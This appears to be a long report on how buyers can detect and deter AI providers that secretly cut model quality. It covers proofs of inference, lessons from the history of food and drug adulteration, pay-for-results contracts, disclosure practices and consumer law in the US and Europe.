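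| Method | What the provider sends | What the checker does | Extra cost to the provider | Whom or what the buyer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The answer, made with an agreed seed | Reruns the text on a trusted copy | None | The checker |
| Activation fingerprints | The answer and a few bytes per token | Reruns the text on a trusted copy | Very small | The checker, and that the right model wrote the text |
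| Attestation | Signed hashes | Checks the signature and hashes | About 3% on a busy single-chip server | The chip maker |
| Full cryptographic proof | A proof of roughly 19 to 140 MB | Checks the proof without the weights | Dozens of times the calculation | The mathematics and the checking software |

### Linking the proof to a tested model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its commitment, so buyers can check which model a host's proofs refer to. Buyers can't do this for a private model, so a developer could commit to a small model, sell it under the name of its best one, and still supply a valid proof with every answer. Buyers also need to know that the committed weights are the ones that produced the published test scores.

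A trusted evaluator could establish this without seeing the weights. After the developer publishes its commitment, the evaluator sends unpublished questions through the ordinary service and requires a proof with each answer. It then publishes the score next to the commitment. Buyers check that the proofs for their own answers refer to the same commitment. If the developer gave the evaluator a better model, the commitment in the evaluator's proofs would differ from the one in the buyers' proofs.

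The developer could also prove the score itself. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts, or how it scores on another measure, such as a safety check. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving 512 tokens would take 131 seconds with a 13-billion-weight model, but they added up timings of separate operations and did not run the whole proof. At that speed, 500 texts of that length would take about 18 hours, which is practical for a test that the developer runs once per version.

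A commitment to the weights alone would leave room for hidden cuts. None of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026 altered the weights, so proofs of the weights would have remained valid. Song's commitment also covers number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for picking tokens. A lower default reasoning effort would require a new commitment, and buyers would see that it didn't match the tested one. The same method could show whether customers are getting the model version described in a safety report. But the first version of Song's method doesn't cover separate models such as safety filters, so a provider could weaken those without changing the commitment.

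### Who offers this in 2026

Much of the software is public. Token-DiFR works with vLLM, which lets customers set a seed for each request. The AI company Prime Intellect has released TOPLOC's code, and the code for Sable and FlashProve is also available.

Commercial use is at an early stage. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company called Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding to sell such proofs. Attestable described its published speeds as alpha results from one H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic for the matrix multiplications. Anthropic has published FlashProve results for Meta's model, but not for Claude. The stated aim of Anthropic's research on protected hardware, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, is to secure model weights and users' data, not to show customers which model answered.

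Hosts that serve open-weight models at the full 16 bits have the most to gain from offering evidence soon. They could publish their sampling code and let customers set the seed, which could prove at almost no cost that they haven't cut precision. They could then charge more than rivals that have.

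## How food and drug adulteration was detected and reduced

Food and medicine are older examples of goods that a seller can secretly make worse. A grocer who mixes chicory into coffee or a manufacturer who dilutes a drug saves money on every sale, and few customers can tell. Chemists, journalists and governments have worked on this problem for two centuries. Several of their methods would also work for AI models, though others depend on things that models lack.

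### From chemistry to law in Britain

In 1820 Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, published the first widely read exposure of adulteration, *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons*. According to Goldberg (2013), the book warned of red lead in cheese, sulphuric acid in vinegar, and fake peppercorns made from linseed, clay and a little cayenne. Earlier pamphlets had exaggerated the problem, but Accum analysed the products and explained how to detect what sellers had added. *Sophistication Detected* (Atkins, 1991) dates the general surge of public interest to Accum's book.

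Accum also saw that the division of labour helped to conceal fraud. In one case from the book, a cheesemaker coloured cheese with a vegetable dye that the supplier had brightened with vermilion. The druggist who sold the vermilion had mixed in cheap red lead, assuming that it would be used in house paint, so the cheesemaker unknowingly sold poisonous cheese. A reseller of model access can similarly deceive customers without knowing it if its supplier secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

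Accum's methods worked best on minerals. Chemists of the time couldn't reliably distinguish one ground plant from another, and in 1850 the British government told Parliament that no test could detect chicory in coffee. The London doctor Arthur Hill Hassall then detected it with a microscope, because the cells of the two plants look different.

The medical journal The Lancet published Hassall's later investigations. Between 1851 and the end of 1854, Hassall bought some 2,500 samples of food and drink and noted each seller's name and address, according to the Quekett Microscopical Club's *Tablemats & microscopy*. Shopkeepers took him for an ordinary customer, so they had no reason to give him anything better than usual. The Lancet printed the sellers' names, and Hassall collected the results in *Food Adulterations* (1855). Customers could then avoid particular shops, but each result described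 one purchase on one day, most shops went untested, and The Lancet couldn't fine anyone.

Parliament passed a law against adulteration in 1860. It allowed local authorities to appoint analysts but gave nobody the power to take samples, so an analyst tested food only if a customer complained and paid for the test, and people rarely complain about a fraud they can't see. A second act, in 1872, let inspectors buy samples. The London parish of Clerkenwell responded by hiring an analyst at £100 a year and appointing an inspector, according to the Wellcome Collection's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell*.

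According to an account in the Wellcome Library, prosecutors still had trouble in court because they had to prove that the food was harmful or adulterated, and where some mixing had become customary, expert witnesses argued endlessly about what "adulterated" meant. An 1875 act made it an offence to sell a customer something that was not of the "nature, substance or quality" they had asked for. The prosecutor then only had to compare what the customer asked for with what the shop supplied.

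The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875* also set out what to do when the seller disputed a result. The officer offered to divide the sample into three sealed parts, one for the seller, one for the analyst and one for the officer to keep. If the seller's expert disagreed with the analyst, the court could send a part to government chemists. A shop could sell a harmless mixture if the label disclosed it. A shopkeeper who had innocently relied on a supplier's written warranty could avoid conviction.

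The act required analysts to report the result of every test each quarter, including passes. One table in the Wellcome Collection's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Islington* lists an inspector's samples of rum, yeast and raspberry jam as genuine. Reporting passes made it possible to calculate a failure rate, which can't be done from a list of offenders alone. Nationally, the rate fell from nearly a fifth of samples in the late 1870s to about a tenth in the 1890s. The law may not explain the whole decline, because inspectors didn't choose shops at random and large retailers with reputations to protect were growing at the same time.

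The 1875 act didn't define good quality for foods that vary naturally. In 1901, the government set a minimum of 3% fat for milk. A dairy whose cows gave milk with 3.6% fat could skim off a sixth of the fat and still pass. A host does much the same when it compresses a model until its benchmark score just passes.

### The American law of 1906

Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, was the campaign's leading figure in the United States. From 1902 he fed preservatives such as borax to a group of young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad", and recorded how they felt. The Science History Institute's *Harvey Washington Wiley* holds that the Food and Drugs Act would probably not have passed in 1906 without him. The final push came from *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat industry, according to *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*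 by the FDA, the agency that now enforces US food and drug law.

As the FDA points out, the 1906 act brought government chemists into factories and led to thousands of product samples and legal actions. Some later critics nonetheless dismissed it as a mere labelling law.

The 1906 act did not require companies to test a new drug before selling it. In 1937 a manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as an "elixir", which killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it under the act only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. A new law in 1938 made companies submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it and let the government set standards for foods. Regulators could then stop an unsafe drug from reaching the market, but they depended on test data from the company that wanted to sell it.

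### Melamine, horsemeat and Ranbaxy

In 2008 milk traders in China exploited a standard test. Laboratories commonly estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, which protein contains:

estimated protein = nitrogen × 6.38

Melamine, a chemical used in plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so this test counts one gram of it as about 4.3 grams of protein. Suppose a trader dilutes milk containing 3.2% protein until added water makes up a fifth of the mixture. Each kilogram then has 6.4 grams less protein than undiluted milk, and adding 1.5 grams of melamine brings the estimate back to normal. Contaminated infant formula made about 300,000 children ill, and six died.

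The nitrogen test had worked well as long as nobody was trying to cheat. A laboratory can separate the protein from the milk before measuring nitrogen, or test for melamine directly. But a melamine test would miss other nitrogen-rich chemicals, so a good inspection measures the protein itself and also looks for likely additives.

The horsemeat scandal of 2013 began when the Food Safety Authority of Ireland tested 27 beef burger products for DNA from other animals and found horse in ten of them and pig in 23. In one burger from the supermarket Tesco, horse made up 29% of the meat. The authority published the brands' names, and EU governments then ran 4,144 tests, 193 of which were positive for horse DNA.

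Customers hadn't tasted the difference, and the suppliers' paperwork described the meat as beef. Laboratories hadn't found the horsemeat earlier because they weren't testing for it. A DNA test can identify a species, but it can't show whether the meat is fresh or nutritious. Most of the horsemeat was probably safe to eat, so the main wrong was that customers hadn't got what they paid for. A host wrongs its customers in the same way when it secretly uses 8-bit weights that do no measurable harm.

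Dinesh Thakur, who joined the large Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy as a manager in 2003, investigated the data behind its applications to regulators and found that the company had invented test results for many products. He resigned in 2005 and took the evidence to the FDA. In 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. It admitted giving false dates for stability tests, which show whether a drug lasts as long as its label promises. Some tests that should have been months apart had taken place within days of each other.

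Testing pills from a pharmacy would probably not have exposed the fraud at Ranbaxy. In 2009 the FDA said it had no evidence that the company's drugs then on sale failed their quality specifications. A pill can pass a test today even if nobody has checked whether it will still work in two years. Thakur was able to find the fraud because, as an insider, he could compare the company's records with what its laboratories had actually done. Even so, nearly eight years passed between his first contact with the FDA and the guilty plea.

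### Do published grades raise quality?

The best-known evidence comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within two months the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined three years of inspections with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and hospital data from all of California.

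A study of restaurant hygiene grade cards found that they raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue before the cards were introduced, but afterwards restaurants graded A took in 5% more than those graded B. The study also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

Some of the higher scores came from lenient inspectors. An A required 90 points, and after the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought it most likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. To show that hygiene had really improved, Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital data.

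That part of the evidence has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used data covering a much longer period and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the grade cards arrived. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found a similar "effect" of grade cards there. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

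In their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen compared with northern and central California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That would require a larger effect in Orange County than in Los Angeles, so the end of the outbreak is a much better explanation.

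Nearly 30 places worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since the 2003 study, and officials often cited the 20% figure. The study still gives good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, but no one knows whether the grades made anyone healthier.

A 5% difference in revenue is also a modest incentive. Under the reputation condition, if a provider earns a $20 margin per $100 of sales and could save another $30 by cutting quality, deterring it would take at least a 30% chance each month of losing that 5% for good. Los Angeles inspected restaurants about twice a year, so the chance of an inspection in any month was about 17%.

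The effect of a grade can depend on how customers see it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp, found that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants compared with others. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to get a second warning. For model services, the closest equivalent would be a quality score next to the price on the page where a buyer chooses a host.

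Grades may not help if one business can spoil another's reputation. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. Hosts that sell an open-weight model under its developer's name have the same temptation.

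### Does a better competitor raise quality?

Bennett and Yin (2014), in *The Market for High-Quality Medicine*, studied what happened when the pharmacy chain MedPlus expanded in Hyderabad, India. The chain wanted to enter 18 neighbourhoods but found suitable premises in only seven. Bennett and Yin compared those seven with the other 11 and two similar neighbourhoods, following 100 small pharmacies in all. Before the expansion and a year later, mystery shoppers bought two common antibiotics from each pharmacy, and a laboratory tested them against India's official standard.

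Where the chain had opened, the small pharmacies' drugs complied about 5% more often than elsewhere and cost 2% less. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the pharmacies had begun buying from fewer wholesalers, which suggests they were choosing suppliers more carefully.

This was a relative gain. Compliance stayed level in the seven neighbourhoods and fell by 5 percentage points in the others, possibly because hot, humid weather had spoiled more of the drugs. The estimate also depends on only about 30 failures, under 4% of the roughly 800 samples the shoppers tested from the small pharmacies.

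A good drug doesn't guarantee good treatment. Miller (2018) found that chain and independent pharmacies in India handled childhood diarrhoea and suspected tuberculosis about equally badly in most respects. Similarly, a hidden instruction can make a genuine model's answers worse.

The strongest experiment took place in Uganda, where many shops sold fake malaria drugs. In *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) worked with non-profit organisations that sold genuine drugs at 20% to 30% below the market price. They randomly chose 49 of 99 villages to get such a seller. About a year later, mystery shoppers in all the villages visited the existing drug shops and asked for medicine for a sick uncle.

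The researchers scanned six pills from each shop with a laser device and compared the pattern of reflected light with that of laboratory-checked genuine pills. In villages without the new seller, 37% of shops sold fakes. With the new seller, that share fell by more than half, and prices fell by about 16%. Roughly half of the improvement may have come from shops that stopped selling the drug. Households also became about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest shop sold fakes.

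Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues think the honest seller helped people judge other sellers. Someone who takes a malaria drug and stays ill may have taken a fake, or may never have had malaria. If neighbours keep recovering with the honest seller's pills, a fake becomes the more likely explanation. Their model predicts a weaker effect from an ordinary profit-seeking competitor, which could sell fakes too. A university or public body could do the same for open-weight models as the honest seller did for drugs, by serving them at the published precision and a fair price. Buyers who got worse answers elsewhere would then have less reason to blame their own prompts.

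Other studies raise doubts about how bad the fakes were. *An Evaluation of Factors Affecting Drug Quality* (Atukunda and Fitzpatrick, 2015) tested 879 malaria drugs from 459 Ugandan outlets with a similar device and found that 17% differed from the genuine brand, but only 3.4% were also likely to be medically ineffective. Most of the bad drugs were diluted, which made the fraud harder for patients to notice, and the bad drugs cost the same as good ones. In contrast, *Prevalence of substandard quality artemether-lumefantrine antimalarial agents in Uganda* (Ocan, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2022) measured the active ingredients of 74 samples in a laboratory and found that 18.9% fell outside the accepted range.

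Estimates of how common fake drugs are also vary between countries. Earlier reports suggested that up to a third of malaria drugs could be fake. Researchers who tested 2,028 samples from Cambodia and Tanzania found no fakes, though some of the drugs were of poor quality, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine in *Fake malaria drugs not as common as previously reported* (2015).

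The Ugandan experiment still shows that the shops' behaviour changed, because it compared similar villages using the same test. But the halving applies to pills that differed from the reference, and nobody knows how many patients those pills harmed. Audits that detect only a changed output distribution also don't measure how much the change harmed users.

### What carries over to AI models

Inspectors need an official reference sample to compare products against. Open-weight models have a better one than any drug, because every copy of the weights is identical and never spoils. But the answers also depend on the chat template and sampling settings, so a developer would have to publish those too, along with a set of reference answers. Otherwise, a host could blame a poor result on an unclear standard.

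Inspectors also have to buy as ordinary customers do. This was easier for Hassall than it is for someone testing an AI model, because a grocer saw only an unfamiliar customer, while a model provider sees the account, the payment details and every question.

The melamine scandal shows the risk of relying on one measurement. If marketplaces ranked hosts only by how often their tool calls had valid syntax, a host could run a much smaller model and still rank well by adding software that corrects the syntax. A fuller inspection would combine a test of which model is running, like the DNA test for horse meat, with tasks whose answers depend on the model's ability.

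Hassall named sellers, but auditors of AI resellers do so less often, so customers can't avoid the bad ones and honest resellers gain nothing from passing. Auditors may reasonably withhold names for fear of making a false accusation. The 1875 act dealt with that risk by giving the seller part of the sample and letting a court order a second analysis. Before publishing, auditors could similarly give the reseller the full record of prompts and answers and ask a second laboratory to repeat the test.

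The same act is a possible model for defining an offence. A rule against supplying a different model, version or precision from the one the customer ordered would avoid arguments about how much quality was lost or what the seller intended. A warranty defence could protect an innocent reseller and shift the case to the company that made the substitution. But the rule wouldn't cover a lower default level of reasoning.

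### Where the comparison fails

A food inspector can keep a sealed sample and test it again months later. A user of an AI service has only the text of the answer, and asking the question again tests the current service, which may have changed since. The closest equivalent to a sealed sample would be a stored seed and activation fingerprint for each answer, which only the provider can supply.

Anyone can buy a genuine malaria pill from its manufacturer and analyse it, but closed models have no public reference version to test. Regulators who relied on Ranbaxy's own records had a similar problem, but they could inspect its factories and test its pills. Checking a closed model would require either an independent body with confidential access to the weights and serving records, or an employee who comes forward.

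The largest difference from food and drugs is that a model's quality depends on what the customer uses it for. Lead in cheese is bad for everyone who eats it, and a drug standard can require between 90% and 110% of the stated dose. No single limit would work for a model, because the 4-bit Llama that lost 59 points on finding facts in long multilingual texts would serve many other customers well. A standard would need a separate limit for each kind of task, and buyers with unusual work would still have to run their own tests.

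## Contracts, disclosure and law

Detecting a quality cut doesn't in itself cost the provider anything. Customers can leave, but that threat is weak when the provider's margin is thin or few of them find out. Contracts and law can add other consequences, such as smaller payments, refunds and fines.

### Paying for results

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, model a provider that can secretly use a cheaper model while charging the agreed price. Their remedy is for the buyer to grade the answers and pay according to the grade. If an answer can only pass or fail, the best contract pays nothing for a fail, and for a pass it pays at least

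payment per pass = cost saved by cheating ÷ (promised model's pass rate − cheap model's pass rate)

Suppose the promised model costs the provider 6 cents per answer and passes 90% of the time, while a cheaper one costs 1 cent and passes 80% of the time. At a flat price of 11 cents per answer, the provider earns 5 cents with the promised model and 10 cents with the cheaper one. If the buyer instead pays only for answers that pass, the two models are equally profitable when the payment equals the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rate, which is 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 cents. The provider then earns an average of 39 cents per answer with either model, and any higher payment makes the promised model more profitable. But the buyer's average bill for the promised model rises from 11 to 45 cents per answer.

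The closer two models are in quality, the more the buyer has to pay to deter the provider from using the cheaper one. Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of CodeLlama, a programming model. The contract cost more on the easier of two tests because the largest model's lead was smaller there. Not knowing the provider's exact costs added about 15%. Small cuts are very expensive to deter this way. If 8-bit weights save 2.7 cents and lower the pass rate by half a percentage point, the buyer would have to pay $5.40 per pass.

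Grading many answers together is much cheaper. Suppose the same provider sells 10,000 answers a month, and the buyer grades a random 100 and pays a bonus if at least 86 are correct. The provider earns the bonus 93% of the time with the promised model and 8% of the time with the cheap one. Using the cheap model all month saves $500, so the bonus must be at least $590 to outweigh that saving. With a $600 bonus and a flat price of 5.4 cents per answer, an honest provider makes about $496 a month, and one that uses the cheap model throughout makes about $488. The buyer still pays about 11 cents per answer on average. A provider that used the cheap model for only a fifth of the answers could still make slightly more than an honest one, so the buyer should set the bonus above the minimum.

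These contracts need a reliable way to grade answers. A buyer can test code by running it, but has to pay an expert or trust another model to judge a contract review. These contracts are therefore most practical for large customers that can negotiate their own terms.

### Paying for text instead of tokens

A provider that bills by the token can also cheat by overstating the count. Artola Velasco and colleagues tested a program that does this, and in the most favourable setting it overcharged users of a small Llama model by 11.2%. With stricter limits on which tokens the model could pick, the gain fell to 1.8% and then 0.28%. A provider could also use the method to appear cheaper than a rival, for example by advertising a price 20% lower and reporting 25% more tokens.

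Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport tokens, because the price then depends only on text the buyer can see and count. If a provider charges $50 per million tokens and a token averages four characters, the equivalent price is $12.50 per million characters. At that price, "Damascus" costs a hundredth of a cent whether the provider reports two tokens or four. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on the characters in the text remove the incentive entirely.

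If buyers paid by the character, the provider's profit would vary more. In a test with a small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, and the losses were mostly on languages other than English, where tokens tend to contain fewer characters. Paying by the character doesn't stop a provider from making answers wordier or using a cheaper model. It also doesn't let buyers check the charge for hidden reasoning, since they have no text to count.

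A fixed price per answer removes the reward for extra tokens but encourages the provider to do less work. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare the two kinds of pricing for services that generate several attempts and return one answer. Leaving aside delays and wrong answers, extra attempts are worthwhile if

value of a correct answer > extra cost ÷ increase in the chance of a correct answer

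Extra attempts that cost 5 cents and raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points are worth paying for if a correct answer is worth more than 50 cents. It would easily be worth that to a lawyer, but might not be to someone asking for a film recommendation. In the three services for which Feng and Stiller had prices, token-based bills rose faster than the cost of the extra work, so those providers had reason to do too much extra work.

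### What providers promise in 2026

Most buyers accept the provider's standard terms. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what nine developers and seven hosts disclose, using documents collected mostly in spring 2026. One person scored the disclosures and a second checked the evidence. All nine developers use version names or dates, but only five document a version that customers can hold fixed. Eight publish a changelog, which usually covers new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave.

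| Provider | Useful commitment or disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated model versions | The GPT-5 safety report doesn't identify the dated version tested |
| Anthropic | Fixed weights for each model ID | Routing, safety filters and sampling can change |
| Google | States which names move to newer models | No disclosure of precision on its cloud service |
| DeepSeek | Release notes record which model a name refers to | One name covered ten releases in 19 months |
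| Together AI | Precision of each model | Terms prohibit benchmarking |
| Groq | States that old names can move to newer models | No disclosure of precision |
| Replicate | A hash identifies each deployed version | No disclosure of precision |

Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose precision. It listed gpt-oss-120b as running in a 4-bit format, while Groq sold the same model without stating a format. Replicate's hashes let a tester confirm later that the deployed version is the one they tested, as long as they trust Replicate to report the hash correctly.

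Promises about quality are weaker still. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) offer the service "as is", with no warranty of accuracy or fitness for a purpose. These terms cover its chat subscriptions, except those under the separate terms of its Irish company. Anthropic can modify the service "at any time without notice" and accepts no liability for changes. Payments are generally non-refundable. Where the law allows a limit, Anthropic caps its total liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so the cap is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month.

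The same terms require at least 30 days' notice of a price increase, which can't take effect until the subscription renews. Worse answers for the same $20 are, in effect, also a price increase, but the terms don't require notice of them.

Cloud companies commonly give business customers credits for downtime, which they usually measure by counting failed requests, so a poor answer that arrives on time counts as a success. A buyer who wants credits for lost quality will probably have to negotiate them and agree with the provider on a test, a reference score and a margin of error. The contract could also require attestation or a shared random seed.

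Standard terms can discourage buyers from checking quality. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly, as Cohere does, or through broad bans on using the service to compete. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit automated access except through an API key or with permission, so an auditor can't run automated tests on the chat service without permission. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test services in good faith for research, auditing or government.

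### A minimal disclosure

Five entries on each endpoint's price page would cover most of the known cuts. The following entries are invented.

| Entry | Example | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version | DeepSeek-R1-0528, with a hash of the weights | A different model behind the same name |
| Precision | 8-bit weights, 16-bit working data | Quantization |
| Routing | All requests go to this model, except those flagged for safety | Use of a cheaper model |
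| Default effort | Medium | Less reasoning for customers who don't choose a level |
| Last change | 2 November 2026: default effort lowered from high | When to repeat a test |

The last entry should also cover deliberate changes to hidden instructions and to how much of a conversation the model receives. Otherwise the list would have revealed only one of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026. Even then, the list wouldn't reveal bugs the provider hasn't found, such as the old software at Azure that ignored customers' effort settings. But customers could have compared Azure's stated effort level with the low scores and seen that something was wrong.

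Abraham and Bucknall suggest three levels of duty. A provider would log any change to components such as routing, hidden instructions or the computing budget. It would update its documentation if the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted beyond a threshold, and repeat its safety tests if the model's abilities or refusals changed substantially. Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds open, and the right ones would depend on the task.

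A provider could lie on such a page, but a customer could sue over a false statement about precision much more easily than over an impression that the answers have got worse.

### Consumer law in the United States and Europe

The main federal rule in the United States is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. The commission doesn't have to prove intent, and it presumes that express claims matter to buyers. A reseller that advertises GPT-5 and supplies a small open-weight model would clearly break this rule. The case against a host that silently uses 8-bit weights is weaker if the host never mentioned precision and the answers are just as good.

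States have similar laws, many of which let customers sue. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, people who have lost money can ask a court for restitution. They would have to show what they lost, which is difficult if they can't tell which answers were affected.

European consumers have stronger rights on paper. Directive 2019/770, which EU countries have written into national law, requires a digital service to match its contract and have the quality and performance consumers can reasonably expect. If a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, the trader normally has to prove that the service met the standard. This helps with the buyer's main problem, which is that the provider has the records. The consumer can first ask for a repair, and then for a lower price or, if the fault is more than minor, cancellation. A general "as is" clause can't remove these rights.

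The directive also limits changes to a service during a subscription. Unless a change is needed to keep the service up to standard, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason, and the trader must inform consumers clearly and not charge them extra for the change. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, consumers generally need advance notice and may cancel free of charge within 30 days. Lowering a model's default effort setting could fall under this rule, although a provider might argue that the effect was minor or that users could restore the old setting. The directive protects consumers, so a law firm that buys API access must usually rely on its contract.

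The EU AI Act adds little for ordinary buyers. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date, supply it to regulators on request, and give certain information to companies that build products on their models. The act lists a model's architecture and number of weights among the required information, but not serving precision or default effort. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but a small loss of accuracy would rarely qualify. Abraham and Bucknall add that European rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining which changes to a running service count.

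### Lawsuits without a decision

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a hidden quality cut in an AI model service. The closest cases are two proposed class actions against Anthropic.

Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., filed *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) on 14 June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*, Kahn alleges that plans advertised as offering "5x" and "20x" usage deliver far less, and wants refunds for subscribers. Anthropic declined to comment. The case is about how much customers can use the service, which makes it simpler than a case about the quality of answers, because a court can compare the advertised multiples with the allowance customers received.

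Isabelo Pascual's lawsuit is closer to the subject. Pascual alleges that Anthropic kept charging full price between 4 March and 6 May 2026, while Claude Code reasoned less well, lost context and used up allowances too quickly. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), a short newsletter item, appears to be the only public report on the case. The complaint relies on problems that Anthropic has acknowledged, so Pascual has evidence that most customers of an AI service would lack. But Anthropic told users about the lower effort default in a dialog, which weakens any claim that it hid that change. Two months of a Pro subscription cost only $40, so few people would sue individually.

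### Apple's slower phones

In January 2017, Apple released a software update that slowed some older iPhones when their batteries were weak. That December, John Poole, who founded the company behind the Geekbench speed test, published scores from many phones. After certain updates, scores for the same model formed separate groups at lower speeds, which ordinary wear would not explain. Apple confirmed the slowdown within days and said it prevented sudden shutdowns.

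The cases against Apple were mainly about what it had told customers. France's consumer authority objected that iPhone owners hadn't been warned that updates could slow their phones, and Apple agreed in 2020 to pay €25 million. The same year, it agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a US class action, and another $113 million to settle with more than 30 states. Apple admitted no wrongdoing in the US settlements, and no court decided whether it had slowed phones to get people to buy new ones.

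Apple had a plausible technical reason, as Anthropic did for reducing long waits in Claude Code, but that didn't excuse Apple's silence. It would be harder for AI customers to build a similar case, because they can't test an old version of a service unless the provider keeps it running. Poole could compare thousands of phones that people still owned, running known software versions.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising engines

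Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moves. The software then lowered emissions so that the cars would pass, but they polluted far more on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure cars' emissions on the road and found that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

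For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for the discrepancy found in road tests. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The admission and the software showed that the company had caused the discrepancy deliberately, which the road tests alone could not. US law already banned devices that weaken emissions controls outside tests, so regulators didn't have to prove harm to a particular driver or neighbour. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to settlements worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back cars. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

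An AI provider could similarly give suspected testers better service, although nobody has shown that any provider does. A contract or law could ban this outright, as the emissions rules did, so that an accuser wouldn't need to prove how much quality ordinary customers had lost.

### Could disclosure do more harm than good?

Providers have reasonable objections to strict disclosure rules. Hosts such as Nebius AI change their services regularly. If every faster kernel required a notice and a new round of tests, useful savings would take longer to reach customers, and customers would miss important notices among the trivial ones. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to object to the cost of compliance and the loss of flexibility.

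A short list of changes that must be reported would avoid much of this problem. A provider could install a faster kernel without a notice if its own tests showed no loss of quality, but would have to report a change in precision or default effort. It could publish most notices on the day of the change, without asking for permission. Software can generate a log of these changes from the server's settings, so even a small host could afford to keep one. But fixed thresholds tempt providers to make changes just below them.

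Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing routing than to disclosing precision. Together AI already publishes the precision of its models, so doing so is unlikely to ruin a provider's business. Detailed routing rules could help competitors, or help attackers avoid safety filters. A provider could instead disclose that it routes some requests, which models it uses and what share of requests goes to each, and show the exact rules only to an auditor bound to secrecy.

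Disclosure could also mislead buyers. Many might avoid an endpoint labelled "8-bit" even if its answers are as good as the original model's, and hosts would then spend money on higher precision that doesn't improve the answers. Publishing test scores next to the precision would reduce this risk.
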